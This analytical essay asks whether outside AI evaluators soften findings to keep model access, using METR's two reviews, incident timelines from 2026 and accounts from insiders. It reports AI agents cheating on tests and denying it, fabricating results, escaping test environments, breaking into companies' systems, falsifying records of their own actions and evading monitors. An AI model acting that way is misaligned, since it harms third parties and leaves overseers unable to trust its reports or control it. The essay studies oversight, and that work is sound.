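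The period without access was also short. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cited an October 11 Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes his warning that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An evaluator that has just regained access may have more reason to be polite than one that has lost it, so an analyst would have to decide whether the October 23 post, whose subject was unlikely to flatter Anthropic, belongs to the dispute or its aftermath.

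### Innocent reasons for more hedging

If the later posts had contained more hedges, the exclusion would have been only one of several possible causes, because measurement was becoming harder in the same months. Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that UK AISI warned in May 2026 that models succeeded so often on its short cyber tasks that the upper error bounds were large. AISI had also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which understated what the models could do. An honest evaluator should hedge more under these conditions than it did a year earlier, when the models failed often enough to give a clear measurement.

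Models also interfere with their own tests. Some recognise that they are being tested, as Astra often did in Apollo's tests, so an evaluator has to qualify any report of good behaviour. UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and found it in all of them, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An evaluator that finds cheating has to qualify its scores, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

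A change in the test can add a qualification to the report. The July agents had access to the open internet and approached real people. To avoid a repeat, UK AISI then tested Astra in simulations, and the title of the September post included the words "in simulations". Those words narrow the claim, but they accurately describe the test.

Staff changes could also explain a change in wording. Adam Beaumont signed UK AISI's review of 2025 as its director, and by September 2026 de Zoete had the job. A new director, editor or lead author can alter a house style within weeks, and an outsider may not know who drafted which report.

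An evaluator may also write more cautiously because readers misunderstood its earlier work, as METR (2025) describes in its notes on scientific communication. Many readers thought its research on time horizons applied to all tasks, but METR meant only software tasks that a computer can score. METR wished it had made the limits clearer in places such as the blog post. When it later found that AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers, it put details of the participants and their projects in the title and subtitle of the main chart. A before-and-after count of cautious wording could therefore show an increase between the two studies even without a dispute between METR and a developer.

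The same notes describe a wording choice that counting hedges would miss. METR considered a title like "Developers Overestimate Speedup", for which it had stronger statistical evidence, but built the title around "AI Slows Down Developers" instead. Neither phrase contains a hedge, but they give quite different impressions of AI tools, and METR thought the first, milder phrase did not do justice to the result.

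### Two versions of one review

Comparing versions of a single document avoids most of these problems. The authors, model and developer stay the same, so the analyst can examine each change instead of looking for a shift in an average. METR made such a comparison possible in March 2026, when it published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Anthropic gave METR a draft of its report on February 11, and METR returned a draft review on February 25. Anthropic then revised the report and sent METR the new text on March 3. METR updated its review and published both versions on March 12, and several passages were milder in the updated version.

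| Subject | Review of the February 11 text | Review of the March 3 text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's disagreements with Anthropic | "2 major and many minor" | "2 major and a number of minor" |
| Anthropic's claim that its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant problem with the reasoning; METR "mostly" agrees | Reasoning sufficient; METR agrees |
| Claims that METR doubts because of misbehaviour in tests | Three | Two |
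| Changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 | "significant enough" to weaken reassurance from the older model | "plausibly significant enough" |
| METR's own measurements of those changes | "very uncertain" | No such qualification |
| Overall risk of catastrophe | "very low but not negligible" | The same |

METR removed two significant objections, six minor ones and one that it had already settled in private. Anthropic had changed its own text after the outside review, so there was less to object to. For instance, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was "under-elicited" on one test of sabotage, meaning that the test had not drawn out the model's full ability. METR had wanted the report to state the model's performance as well. Anthropic told METR privately that performance was low, then added information to the report, and METR dropped the point. The review had led to a better report,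 but a reader who saw only METR's two texts might suspect that Anthropic had talked METR out of its criticism.

METR listed the removed objections in an appendix to both versions, so readers can check what happened to them. Some of their substance remains in the later version. METR removed its objection that Anthropic should state more clearly which abilities sabotage would require, but it still objects to the lack of falsifiable predictions about what the model can do. It also removed a minor objection based on the model's habit of explaining away incomplete work, but kept the habit in its list of misaligned behaviour. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the earlier, more critical version, which an evaluator trying to hide its objections would be unlikely to do.

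The added "plausibly" is harder to explain, because the Anthropic passage that METR quotes there is identical in both reviews. METR also cut its request there for experimental evidence. The list of removed objections does not include this cut, though a general note mentions changes to a few other objections. Anthropic may have added supporting material elsewhere in its report, or METR may have reconsidered.

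METR may also have changed the wording to protect confidential information. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed both documents before publication, and METR rephrased one minor objection to reveal less about the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That is almost certainly the objection in which METR added "plausibly" and removed "uncertain". METR says the redacted information did not matter to any major conclusion, and a single adverb is weak evidence. Still, the comparison identifies a sentence that an outsider could ask METR a precise question about. Counting hedges would have missed this edit, because the added hedge offsets the removed one.

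The comparison also covers only published texts. METR has not released the February 25 draft, and Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR hopes to exclude that right from future agreements. Readers could use the same method to judge the edits to tone in the Hugging Face report if its investigators released the draft they sent to OpenAI.

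## Do later incidents show that earlier reports left something out?

Outsiders can find changes between versions of a report only if they can see both versions. A later incident gives them something else to check the report against, as a default does for a credit rating. If a model breaks into a company's network in July, they can check whether its evaluators warned of this in their June report. If there was no warning, the evaluators may have withheld a finding, but they may also have never run the right test, or run it and noticed nothing.

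### Five explanations for a missing warning

The reader first establishes when the incident happened, when each party learned of it and when the public did. The reader then collects every earlier public report on the model, including the developer's system card, and checks which version each evaluator tested. Finally, the reader sorts each difference between the reports and the later events into one of five classes. In the table, the evaluator from the earlier invented case tests an agent on a simulated network, and the released model later attacks a real one.

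| Class | In the invented case | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Nobody gave the agent a network to attack | A full list of the tests that evaluators ran |
| Tested and missed | The agent failed all ten attempts, or nobody noticed that it had succeeded | Logs, and a credible account of who read them |
| Found and published | The report gives "6 of 10 runs" | The report |
| Found and softened | The notes give "6 of 10", and the report has "may be able to" | Notes, drafts or a witness to what the evaluator believed |
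| Found and withheld | The notes give "6 of 10", and the report does not mention the attack | Notes or messages from before publication |

A gap in an earlier report counts against the evaluator's candour only if the evaluator softened or withheld a finding. Showing either requires evidence of what the evaluator knew when it published. Without that evidence, the reader should leave the gap unexplained. A single incident can also involve several gaps. An evaluator may have reported that a model habitually cheated but never tested whether several copies would cheat together.

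### What readers could have known before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8, 2026 and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were involved and disclosed this the next day. The main earlier reports were METR's Frontier Risk Report from May, METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The last two came out on June 26.

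The internal research model that did most of the damage seems to belong under "never tested". OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes no report on it. METR had access to OpenAI's most capable internal models in February and March, but OpenAI was still training this one after agents began leaving each other messages in May. METR had already argued in a January 2025 post that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them just before release is not enough.

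GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another read ten protected rows of a dataset. For Sol, a relevant warning was already public. In METR's June tests, the model had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and had extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The July agents were also trying to fool a scorer, so METR had found and published the behavior behind the attack. OpenAI had disclosed it too, in a system card that R&D World quotes as describing "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

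METR did not warn that hundreds of agents might cheat together or break into another company to do it. It had focused on Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment, and it described no test in which many agents shared a network. The group behaviour therefore also seems to belong under "never tested". METR did mention one hint of it, OpenAI's reports of attempts by the model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

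METR's reassurance that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehaviour looks weaker after July. It rested partly on the company's extensive monitoring of its internal deployments, but OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack until July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. But METR was writing about tendencies such as systematic power-seeking, and the July agents ran in a test environment without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in production. METR may have overestimated how much of the company's work the monitoring covered, which would be an honest mistake rather than a softened finding.

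Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that in tests by Apollo Research, another evaluator, Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it knew it was being tested. Sol might notice tests less often, or it might have learned not to say when it does.

METR's omissions about events inside OpenAI are harder to classify. Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. A month later, METR wrote that OpenAI had shared internal incidents with it, including a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. METR did not mention a message board or internet access.

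OpenAI may not have told METR about the board, in which case METR had nothing to withhold. This is plausible because, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents were unaware of the board in early July. METR may also have known about the episode and either covered it with the general phrase about restrictions or left it out to protect OpenAI's confidential information. A dated copy of what OpenAI sent METR before June 26 would show whether OpenAI had told METR about the board.

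Outsiders have no way to demand that copy. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". On September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a letter asking it to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and to say whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Dated answers would help to show what OpenAI could have told METR in June, but not what it actually told METR.

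The Frontier Risk Report gave a better general warning. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, and it expected the plausible robustness of these deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months".

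The July events fit that conclusion fairly well. Agents created 22 administrator accounts in OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI removed them within about a day of the July 19 alert. The agents were only partly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them and knew they were running but didn't know what they were doing.

It is very unlikely that any of the unflattering claims METR left out of the May report concerned the message board, because METR's assessment period ended on March 16 and OpenAI dates the first messages to May. One of the omitted claims could still have concerned weaknesses in OpenAI's network controls, and outsiders could not tell.

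METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) also described a METR researcher who played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for current models, because monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. That judgment depended on monitors being able to read a model's reasoning. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions, and the company later planned more monitoring of agents' reasoning. This suggests that the July test environment did not fully meet METR's condition, but the report had disclosed the condition, so a careful reader in June could have asked whether it held.

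### The intrusions during Irregular's tests

In other cases in 2026, models broke into real companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Irregular provides simulated networks for "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Some of the machines had internet access by mistake, though the models' instructions said there was none.

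Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found six runs in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

In four of the six runs, Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the last, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

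Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April and said neither it nor Irregular had known of the misconfiguration until the July review. If so, these intrusions belong under "tested and missed", because the evidence was already in the transcripts. This is believable because the six runs make up about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything either. But Anthropic and Irregular would both look worse if they had known earlier, and no outsider has published a check of the claim. Anthropic acknowledged that reading the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly could have revealed the problem sooner.

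Anthropic later reported a fourth hacking incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The July review may have missed it, or it may have fallen outside the review.

Meta disclosed its case on August 5. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports that Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular, was investigating, and would publish a full retrospective. In *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, Pardesi and Dey (2026) reported that Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and said there were "no current open issues". OpenAI also had incidents in Irregular's tests, separate from the Hugging Face attack, and blamed them on a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access.

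A Wall Street Journal report made Google's case public in September. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. In one case the model guessed a password, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in public online repositories. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model had stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the companies knew. Google also said it had notified the authorities.

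### Who knew, and when they told the public

Irregular confirmed on September 18 that all four developers' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. With the July date, we can separate how long the incidents went unnoticed from how long disclosure took once they were known. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May, though Anthropic's earliest were in April.

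| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | Public disclosure | Time from knowing to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | OpenAI found the link on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, without naming OpenAI; OpenAI on July 21 | 1 day for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | From April | Anthropic on July 24; it told Irregular and the victims it could reach on July 27 | Anthropic on July 30 | 6 days |
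| Meta's model in Irregular's tests | May | Irregular told Meta in late July | Meta on August 5 | About a week |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | May | Irregular told OpenAI in late July | By August 7 | Under two weeks |
| Google's model in Irregular's tests | May | Irregular told Google at the end of July | Google on September 18, after the press report | About seven weeks |
| Agents in UK AISI's own tests | Late July | UK AISI, by August 4 | UK AISI on August 4 | Under two weeks |

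In the Irregular cases, most of the time between the intrusions and their disclosure seems to have passed before anyone knew about them. Google disclosed its incident about four months after it happened, and more than half of that time passed before Irregular told Google about it. Once a company knows about an intrusion, it may need time to warn victims, fix the security gap and work out what happened. Those tasks could take one or two weeks, and even a longer delay would not show that the company meant to hide anything.

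The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had decided it did not have to disclose the hacks publicly, which is better evidence than the delay. According to ETV Bharat, this was because Google believed its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a fair argument about how far the model went, since it stopped without doing further damage. But the model had already used a guessed password and other companies' credentials to enter their systems, and a customer deciding how much freedom to give Gemini would want to know that.

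This was a deliberate omission by a developer, and Google openly defended it. It doesn't show that Irregular softened an assessment of Gemini, or that Google hid the hacks from the people they affected.

The separate announcements also made the incidents look unrelated. Constantin argues that the apparent loss of control of four models by four companies was largely one problem at one supplier. A reader in August would therefore have overestimated the number of independent failures and underestimated how many developers the shared one had affected.

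### What Irregular left out in August

On August 7, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had experienced the problem. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and the company could not "go into further details". Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

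A week later, Irregular published a post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in which it wrote that "a few interactions" with its test environments had led "some models" to take offensive action in the real world. According to Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the company attributed the incidents to "human oversight". The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, complained in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) that Irregular gave no total. It cited Alan Woodward, a computer scientist who had told The Record that the ambiguous language made several compromises sound like one. Nine days after the post-mortem, The Blaze still listed only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the clients involved.

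This is the best evidence of withholding in any of these cases, because Irregular's own dated statements show that it knew about a fourth client when the public knew of only three, so there is no need to guess what it had noticed. Irregular may well have owed Google confidentiality, and an evaluator has good reason not to name a client that has not yet spoken publicly. Reporting only the number of incidents would have revealed less than naming the client, though even an anonymous fourth client would have led journalists to look for its name.

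Irregular's phrase "a few" is harder to judge. Anthropic had already counted six runs, and Google later confirmed three intrusions, so the phrase seems low if Irregular was counting runs. But it may have been counting exercises, or faults in its set-up. Readers can't add up the victims from the developers' statements either, because Opus 4.7 and Gemini each attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional one, and it could have been the same company.

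Irregular was also writing about its own mistake, so it had a reason to be vague unrelated to pleasing developers. It left out something important that it knew, but this is weak evidence about whether it tones down its findings in reports on clients' models.

### How UK AISI reported its own incidents

UK AISI was in a similar position after its own agents took unsanctioned actions in late July, but in its August 4 report it named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved. It also reported 19 instances in 122 attempts, from which readers could calculate a rate of about 16 per cent. Irregular gave no figures from which readers could calculate a rate.

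Both developers disputed how much the result meant. Anthropic called the tests "not representative" of its production models, and OpenAI said they did not reflect how the public typically uses its AI, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*. So UK AISI published a result that neither company welcomed, even though it depends on both for early access.

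The contrast with Irregular partly reflects different circumstances. UK AISI is a public body and was reporting on tests it had run for its own purposes, whereas Irregular was working for clients. UK AISI had also given its agents internet access on purpose, so it had no accidental connection to admit to. Its report shows that an access-dependent evaluator can publish an embarrassing incident quickly and in detail. But outsiders know only about the incidents it chose to report, so they can't tell whether it left anything else out.

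### Hindsight and the softened reports that nobody rechecks

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. METR's remark about Sol asking another instance to hide evidence was one detail among many in June, but after July it looks like a clue to the message board. OpenAI acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. To judge the staff who let the test continue after the June 27 alert, an outsider would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out harmless.

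A fairer check would be to give the June report, along with reports on models that caused no known incident, to people who don't know what happened in July. They would predict which model was most likely to cause trouble, and what kind. If they could not pick out Sol, its report did not contain the clear warning that later readers find in it. Cheating alone would be a poor clue, since UK AISI found it in all five frontier models it checked.

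Checking reports only after incidents also misses softened reports on models that never cause one, because nobody has a reason to go back to them. Suppose evaluators publish 100 reports and soften a serious finding in 20 of them. If 5 per cent of the models in both the softened and the honest group later cause a publicly known incident, readers will recheck one softened report and four honest ones. Someone who treats every incident as proof of softening will wrongly accuse the evaluators in four of those five cases and never check the other 19 softened reports.

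Softened reports may well cover more dangerous models. If 20 per cent of the models in 20 softened reports caused incidents, readers would recheck four of those reports, along with four honest ones, but not the other 16 softened reports. Even in the four softened reports they rechecked, the softening would go undetected unless somebody produced evidence of what the evaluators had known.

Checking later incidents also misses a softened report if the developer learns of the danger from the private report and fixes the fault before release, because no incident follows.

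Reports of near-misses would give outsiders more cases to check. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), formal reporting systems in fields such as aviation and healthcare collect extensive data on near-misses as well as accidents. For AI agents, the public still depends largely on what companies choose to announce. Without the Wall Street Journal's report, Gemini's three intrusions might never have been included in the comparison.

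## What can former staff and other insiders establish?

Later incidents can reveal that a report lacked a warning, but not what its writers knew. People who worked on the report may be able to supply that information. A former employee may have kept an early draft, remember the developer asking the evaluator to cut something, or know why a team never wrote up a result. If the developer made its request by telephone, or the evaluator decided to stay quiet, there may be no document, in which case a witness is the only possible source.

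### Grading a witness

Suppose a former employee of the evaluator in the invented case tells a journalist that the evaluator changed "6 of 10 runs" to "may be able to complete some attacks". Her statement is much stronger evidence if she wrote the original sentence or watched a colleague change it than if she heard about the change afterwards. Even if she watched the lead author rewrite the sentence, she may be guessing when she says he did it to please the developer, unless he said so.

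A dated draft would let other people check a change to the report without relying on an insider's memory. Emails, like those in the SEC's case against Egan-Jones, are better still because they may contain the reason for the change.

A second witness strengthens an insider's account only if they learned the facts independently. Ten newspapers that quote the same interview add no evidence to it, and neither do two colleagues who heard about the edit to the report from the insider.

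An insider's motives also affect how credible their account is. A dismissed employee may want revenge, while one who still hopes to work in the field has a reason to be kind or say nothing. Readers should be slower to believe an unsupported claim from someone with a grievance, but the grievance hardly matters if she produces a genuine draft of the report. People also deserve more trust when they say something against their own interests, as METR did in its published admissions.

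No former employee of METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI, CAISI or a commercial tester such as Irregular seems to have alleged on the record that their employer softened findings to please a developer. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. If evaluators routinely buried serious findings, somebody would probably have quit over it and said so by now. But the field is small, and someone who accuses one evaluator may find it harder to get a job at the others. Contracts may also forbid former staff to speak.

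### The unpublished red-teaming report

The nearest case involves the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI. In October 2024, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, held a red-teaming exercise (an organised attempt to make AI systems misbehave) at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in an online qualifying round run with NIST, and the 30 highest scorers went on to Arlington. There they formed two teams and attacked products submitted by four companies. They also judged how useful a NIST catalogue of AI risks was for planning such attacks.

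The magazine WIRED investigated what happened to the results. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, they could get Meta's Llama model to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. They also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

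In *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a personal site at Williams College, one participant writes that "the report we wrote, documenting the vulnerabilities and exploits we deployed, was never published." The same person's account of the event, *Red Teaming 2*, matches the organisers' paper on the 30 finalists and the four targets, but gives the number of entrants as over 500 instead of 457, a slip that an honest witness could easily make. Several other people told WIRED that the report had been withheld, so the omission itself is well established.

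The reason is much less certain. WIRED's sources said the aim was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The participant at Williams hints at the same explanation, noting that it was January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. However, the participant does not claim to have witnessed the decision. A former NIST staff member told WIRED that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. If releasing them was already that hard, the change of president may have been only part of the cause.

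There are other explanations. An anonymous participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had shifted its focus to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. The administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of red-teaming, so hostility to testing itself is unlikely to be the reason. But the plan also called for removing terms such as "misinformation" from NIST's framework, which is consistent with an objection to the report's subjects. NIST may also have disliked the criticism of its own categories, or worried about publishing 139 working attacks on named products. Concern about publishing the attacks would justify cutting the methods, but probably not the number of attacks or the kinds of harm.

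Neither NIST nor its parent department, Commerce, commented to WIRED, and no memo or email ordering anyone to hold the report back seems to be public. A year after the exercise, the organisers' paper still referred only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" and gave no count of the vulnerabilities. The people who know most may still be bound by promises or may prefer not to embarrass a partner.

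This case shows that a finished report can go unpublished for reasons unrelated to model access. The companies had volunteered their products, the red teamers had no future access to protect, and the government apparently decided to withhold the report. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether METR or Apollo would drop a finding to please OpenAI.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Neither they nor OpenAI has accused METR of softening anything, so their case is relevant to what evaluators can learn from a developer's staff but not to what evaluators then write.

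Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information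 with outsiders and believe OpenAI punished them for their safety advocacy.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers because an investigation found they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The investigation followed a September 1 article in The Information about the design of GPT-6 Astra. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in the app Signal. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside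 evaluator. OpenAI also denied firing anyone for raising concerns, said it generally keeps employment matters private, and agreed with the researchers' public recommendations on outside evaluators and readable reasoning.

Each researcher witnessed what OpenAI said in the dismissal meeting, but not how its leaders reached the decision. OpenAI knows its own reasons, but it has published no documents that would let an outsider check them. Both sides have reputations to protect. The disappearing messages may have erased the record that could have cleared the researchers or supported the company. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so using them is not in itself a sign of guilt. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

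OpenAI has a real interest in secrecy. When Anthropic agreed to give METR staff employee-like access, it also told its employees not to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks. The blog thezvi, which is sympathetic to the researchers, acknowledges that OpenAI could have good reasons that it can't easily publish. The blog also points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the researchers' recommendations whether or not it meant it.

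The dispute did reveal that people inside OpenAI had argued over the limits of the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that outsiders could not view its intellectual property. METR and its co-investigators had disclosed the limits of their work, but readers of their report could not have known about the argument.

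The dismissals may also affect later reports. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Their evidence is second-hand, and the colleagues have not spoken publicly. But an engineer who has seen an agent switch off a monitor could plausibly have told a visiting evaluator before the dismissals and keep quiet after them. The evaluator would then honestly publish a milder report, and comparing its notes with the published text would not reveal what the engineer had withheld.

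METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. An evaluator that needs OpenAI's cooperation has a reason to stay out of the dispute, but so does any outside organisation that doesn't know the facts. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back that autumn. In November, according to Inc. Russia, it announced a pilot that would give METR, Apollo and two other organisations access to its internal systems, though OpenAI would keep the right to withhold some material.

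### Contracts and whistleblower laws

Besides promising confidentiality, departing staff may sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism even if it is true and already public. OpenAI once asked departing employees to accept such terms or risk losing their vested equity, and dropped the practice in 2024 after it became public.

An evaluator's former employee may be restricted both by the evaluator's contract with the developer and by her own employment contract. Under OpenAI's two-year confidentiality clause, someone who tested a model in 2025 could perhaps disclose a bare success rate in 2027, but her employment contract might still forbid it.

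Whistleblower laws override some of these promises, though they differ in whom they cover.

| Law | Evaluator staff it reaches | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025) | Generally none, because it covers certain safety employees of the developers themselves | Catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, to authorities or inside the company |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Anyone who knows the secret | A suspected crime or other violation of law, in confidence, to a government official or lawyer |
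| US federal whistleblower law, as amended in 2012 | Federal employees, including those at NIST and CAISI | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or serious public danger, including when it results from censored research |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers in Britain, including at UK AISI | Lawbreaking, danger to health or safety, or concealment of either, with stricter conditions for going to the press |

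The main difficulty is that softening a finding usually breaks no law. If METR reported "may be able to" where its notes had "6 of 10", a former employee would have trouble calling the change a crime or a danger to public safety, unless the attack itself was very serious. The 2012 American amendment comes closest to covering this, because it expressly mentions censorship of research. It might protect a NIST employee who revealed why the Arlington report never appeared, if she reasonably believed that withholding it created a serious danger, but not an employee of a private evaluator. In Britain, a civil servant would lose whistleblower protection if the disclosure broke the Official Secrets Act.

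Politicians have focused on protecting developers' employees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect the company's whistleblowers. Better protection for these employees would also help evaluators, who rely on what they say, but it would not free an evaluator's own staff to describe edits to its reports.

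### Asking researchers in confidence

Respondents to an anonymous survey risk less than whistleblowers because they don't have to name an employer or hand over a draft. Researchers can therefore estimate how common a practice is even if nobody is willing to describe a particular case in public. However, outsiders can't check the individual answers.

In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers from 208 published trials of public health programmes on matters such as diet, exercise and smoking. They asked whether the trial's funder had done any of seven things, including delaying publication until a better moment, asking for different conclusions, or trying to discredit the researchers. Researchers from 104 trials responded, and 18 of the 98 who answered these questions (18 per cent) reported at least one such event. Nine said the funder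 had been reluctant to publish because it considered the results unfavourable, which was the most common event reported. Six said the funder had asked them to alter their conclusions.

Half of the authors responded, and they may not be typical. The true figure could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if none of those who did not respond had experienced suppression, to 59 per cent, if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think 18 per cent is too low, partly because their sample came from published trials and so missed any that a funder had blocked completely. Authors may also have been afraid to answer honestly, even in confidence.

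In their results, nobody with industry funding reported an event, while 28 per cent of those funded by government agencies other than dedicated research agencies did. This gives some reason to doubt that companies are the worst offenders, but the numbers were small, and the differences between kinds of funder could easily be due to chance.

The survey measured pressure from funders, so a researcher who refused to change a conclusion would count the same as one who gave in. All seven questions were about something the funder did, so an author who dropped an awkward result before the funder saw it could truthfully answer no to each. A survey of AI evaluators would need a separate question about this, such as "In the past two years, have you weakened or left out a finding to protect access to a model?"

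### Hiding the answer behind a die

Some people would not answer that question honestly even in an anonymous survey, because in a small organisation a job title and a year of joining may identify them. Randomised response protects them by adding chance to the answers. *Sample Size Determination for Interval Estimation* explains Stanley Warner's original version from 1965, in which the respondent uses a device such as a die to determine whether to respond to a sensitive statement or to its opposite, and the interviewer doesn't know which. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (2019) describes a simpler version, forced randomised response, in which the device sometimes determines the answer itself.

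A survey could ask AI evaluators whether they have softened a finding, and have each person privately roll a die before answering. Anyone who rolls a 1 says yes, anyone who rolls a 6 says no, and everyone else answers truthfully. On average, two-thirds of respondents answer truthfully, one-sixth have to say yes and one-sixth have to say no. A colleague who learned that someone had said yes could not be sure that the person had softened a finding.

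Suppose that 150 people take part and 45 of them, or 30 per cent, say yes. The die would have forced about 25 of them to do so. That leaves about 20 truthful yes answers among the 100 or so people who answered freely, which implies that 20 per cent have softened a finding. In symbols, if π is the true share,

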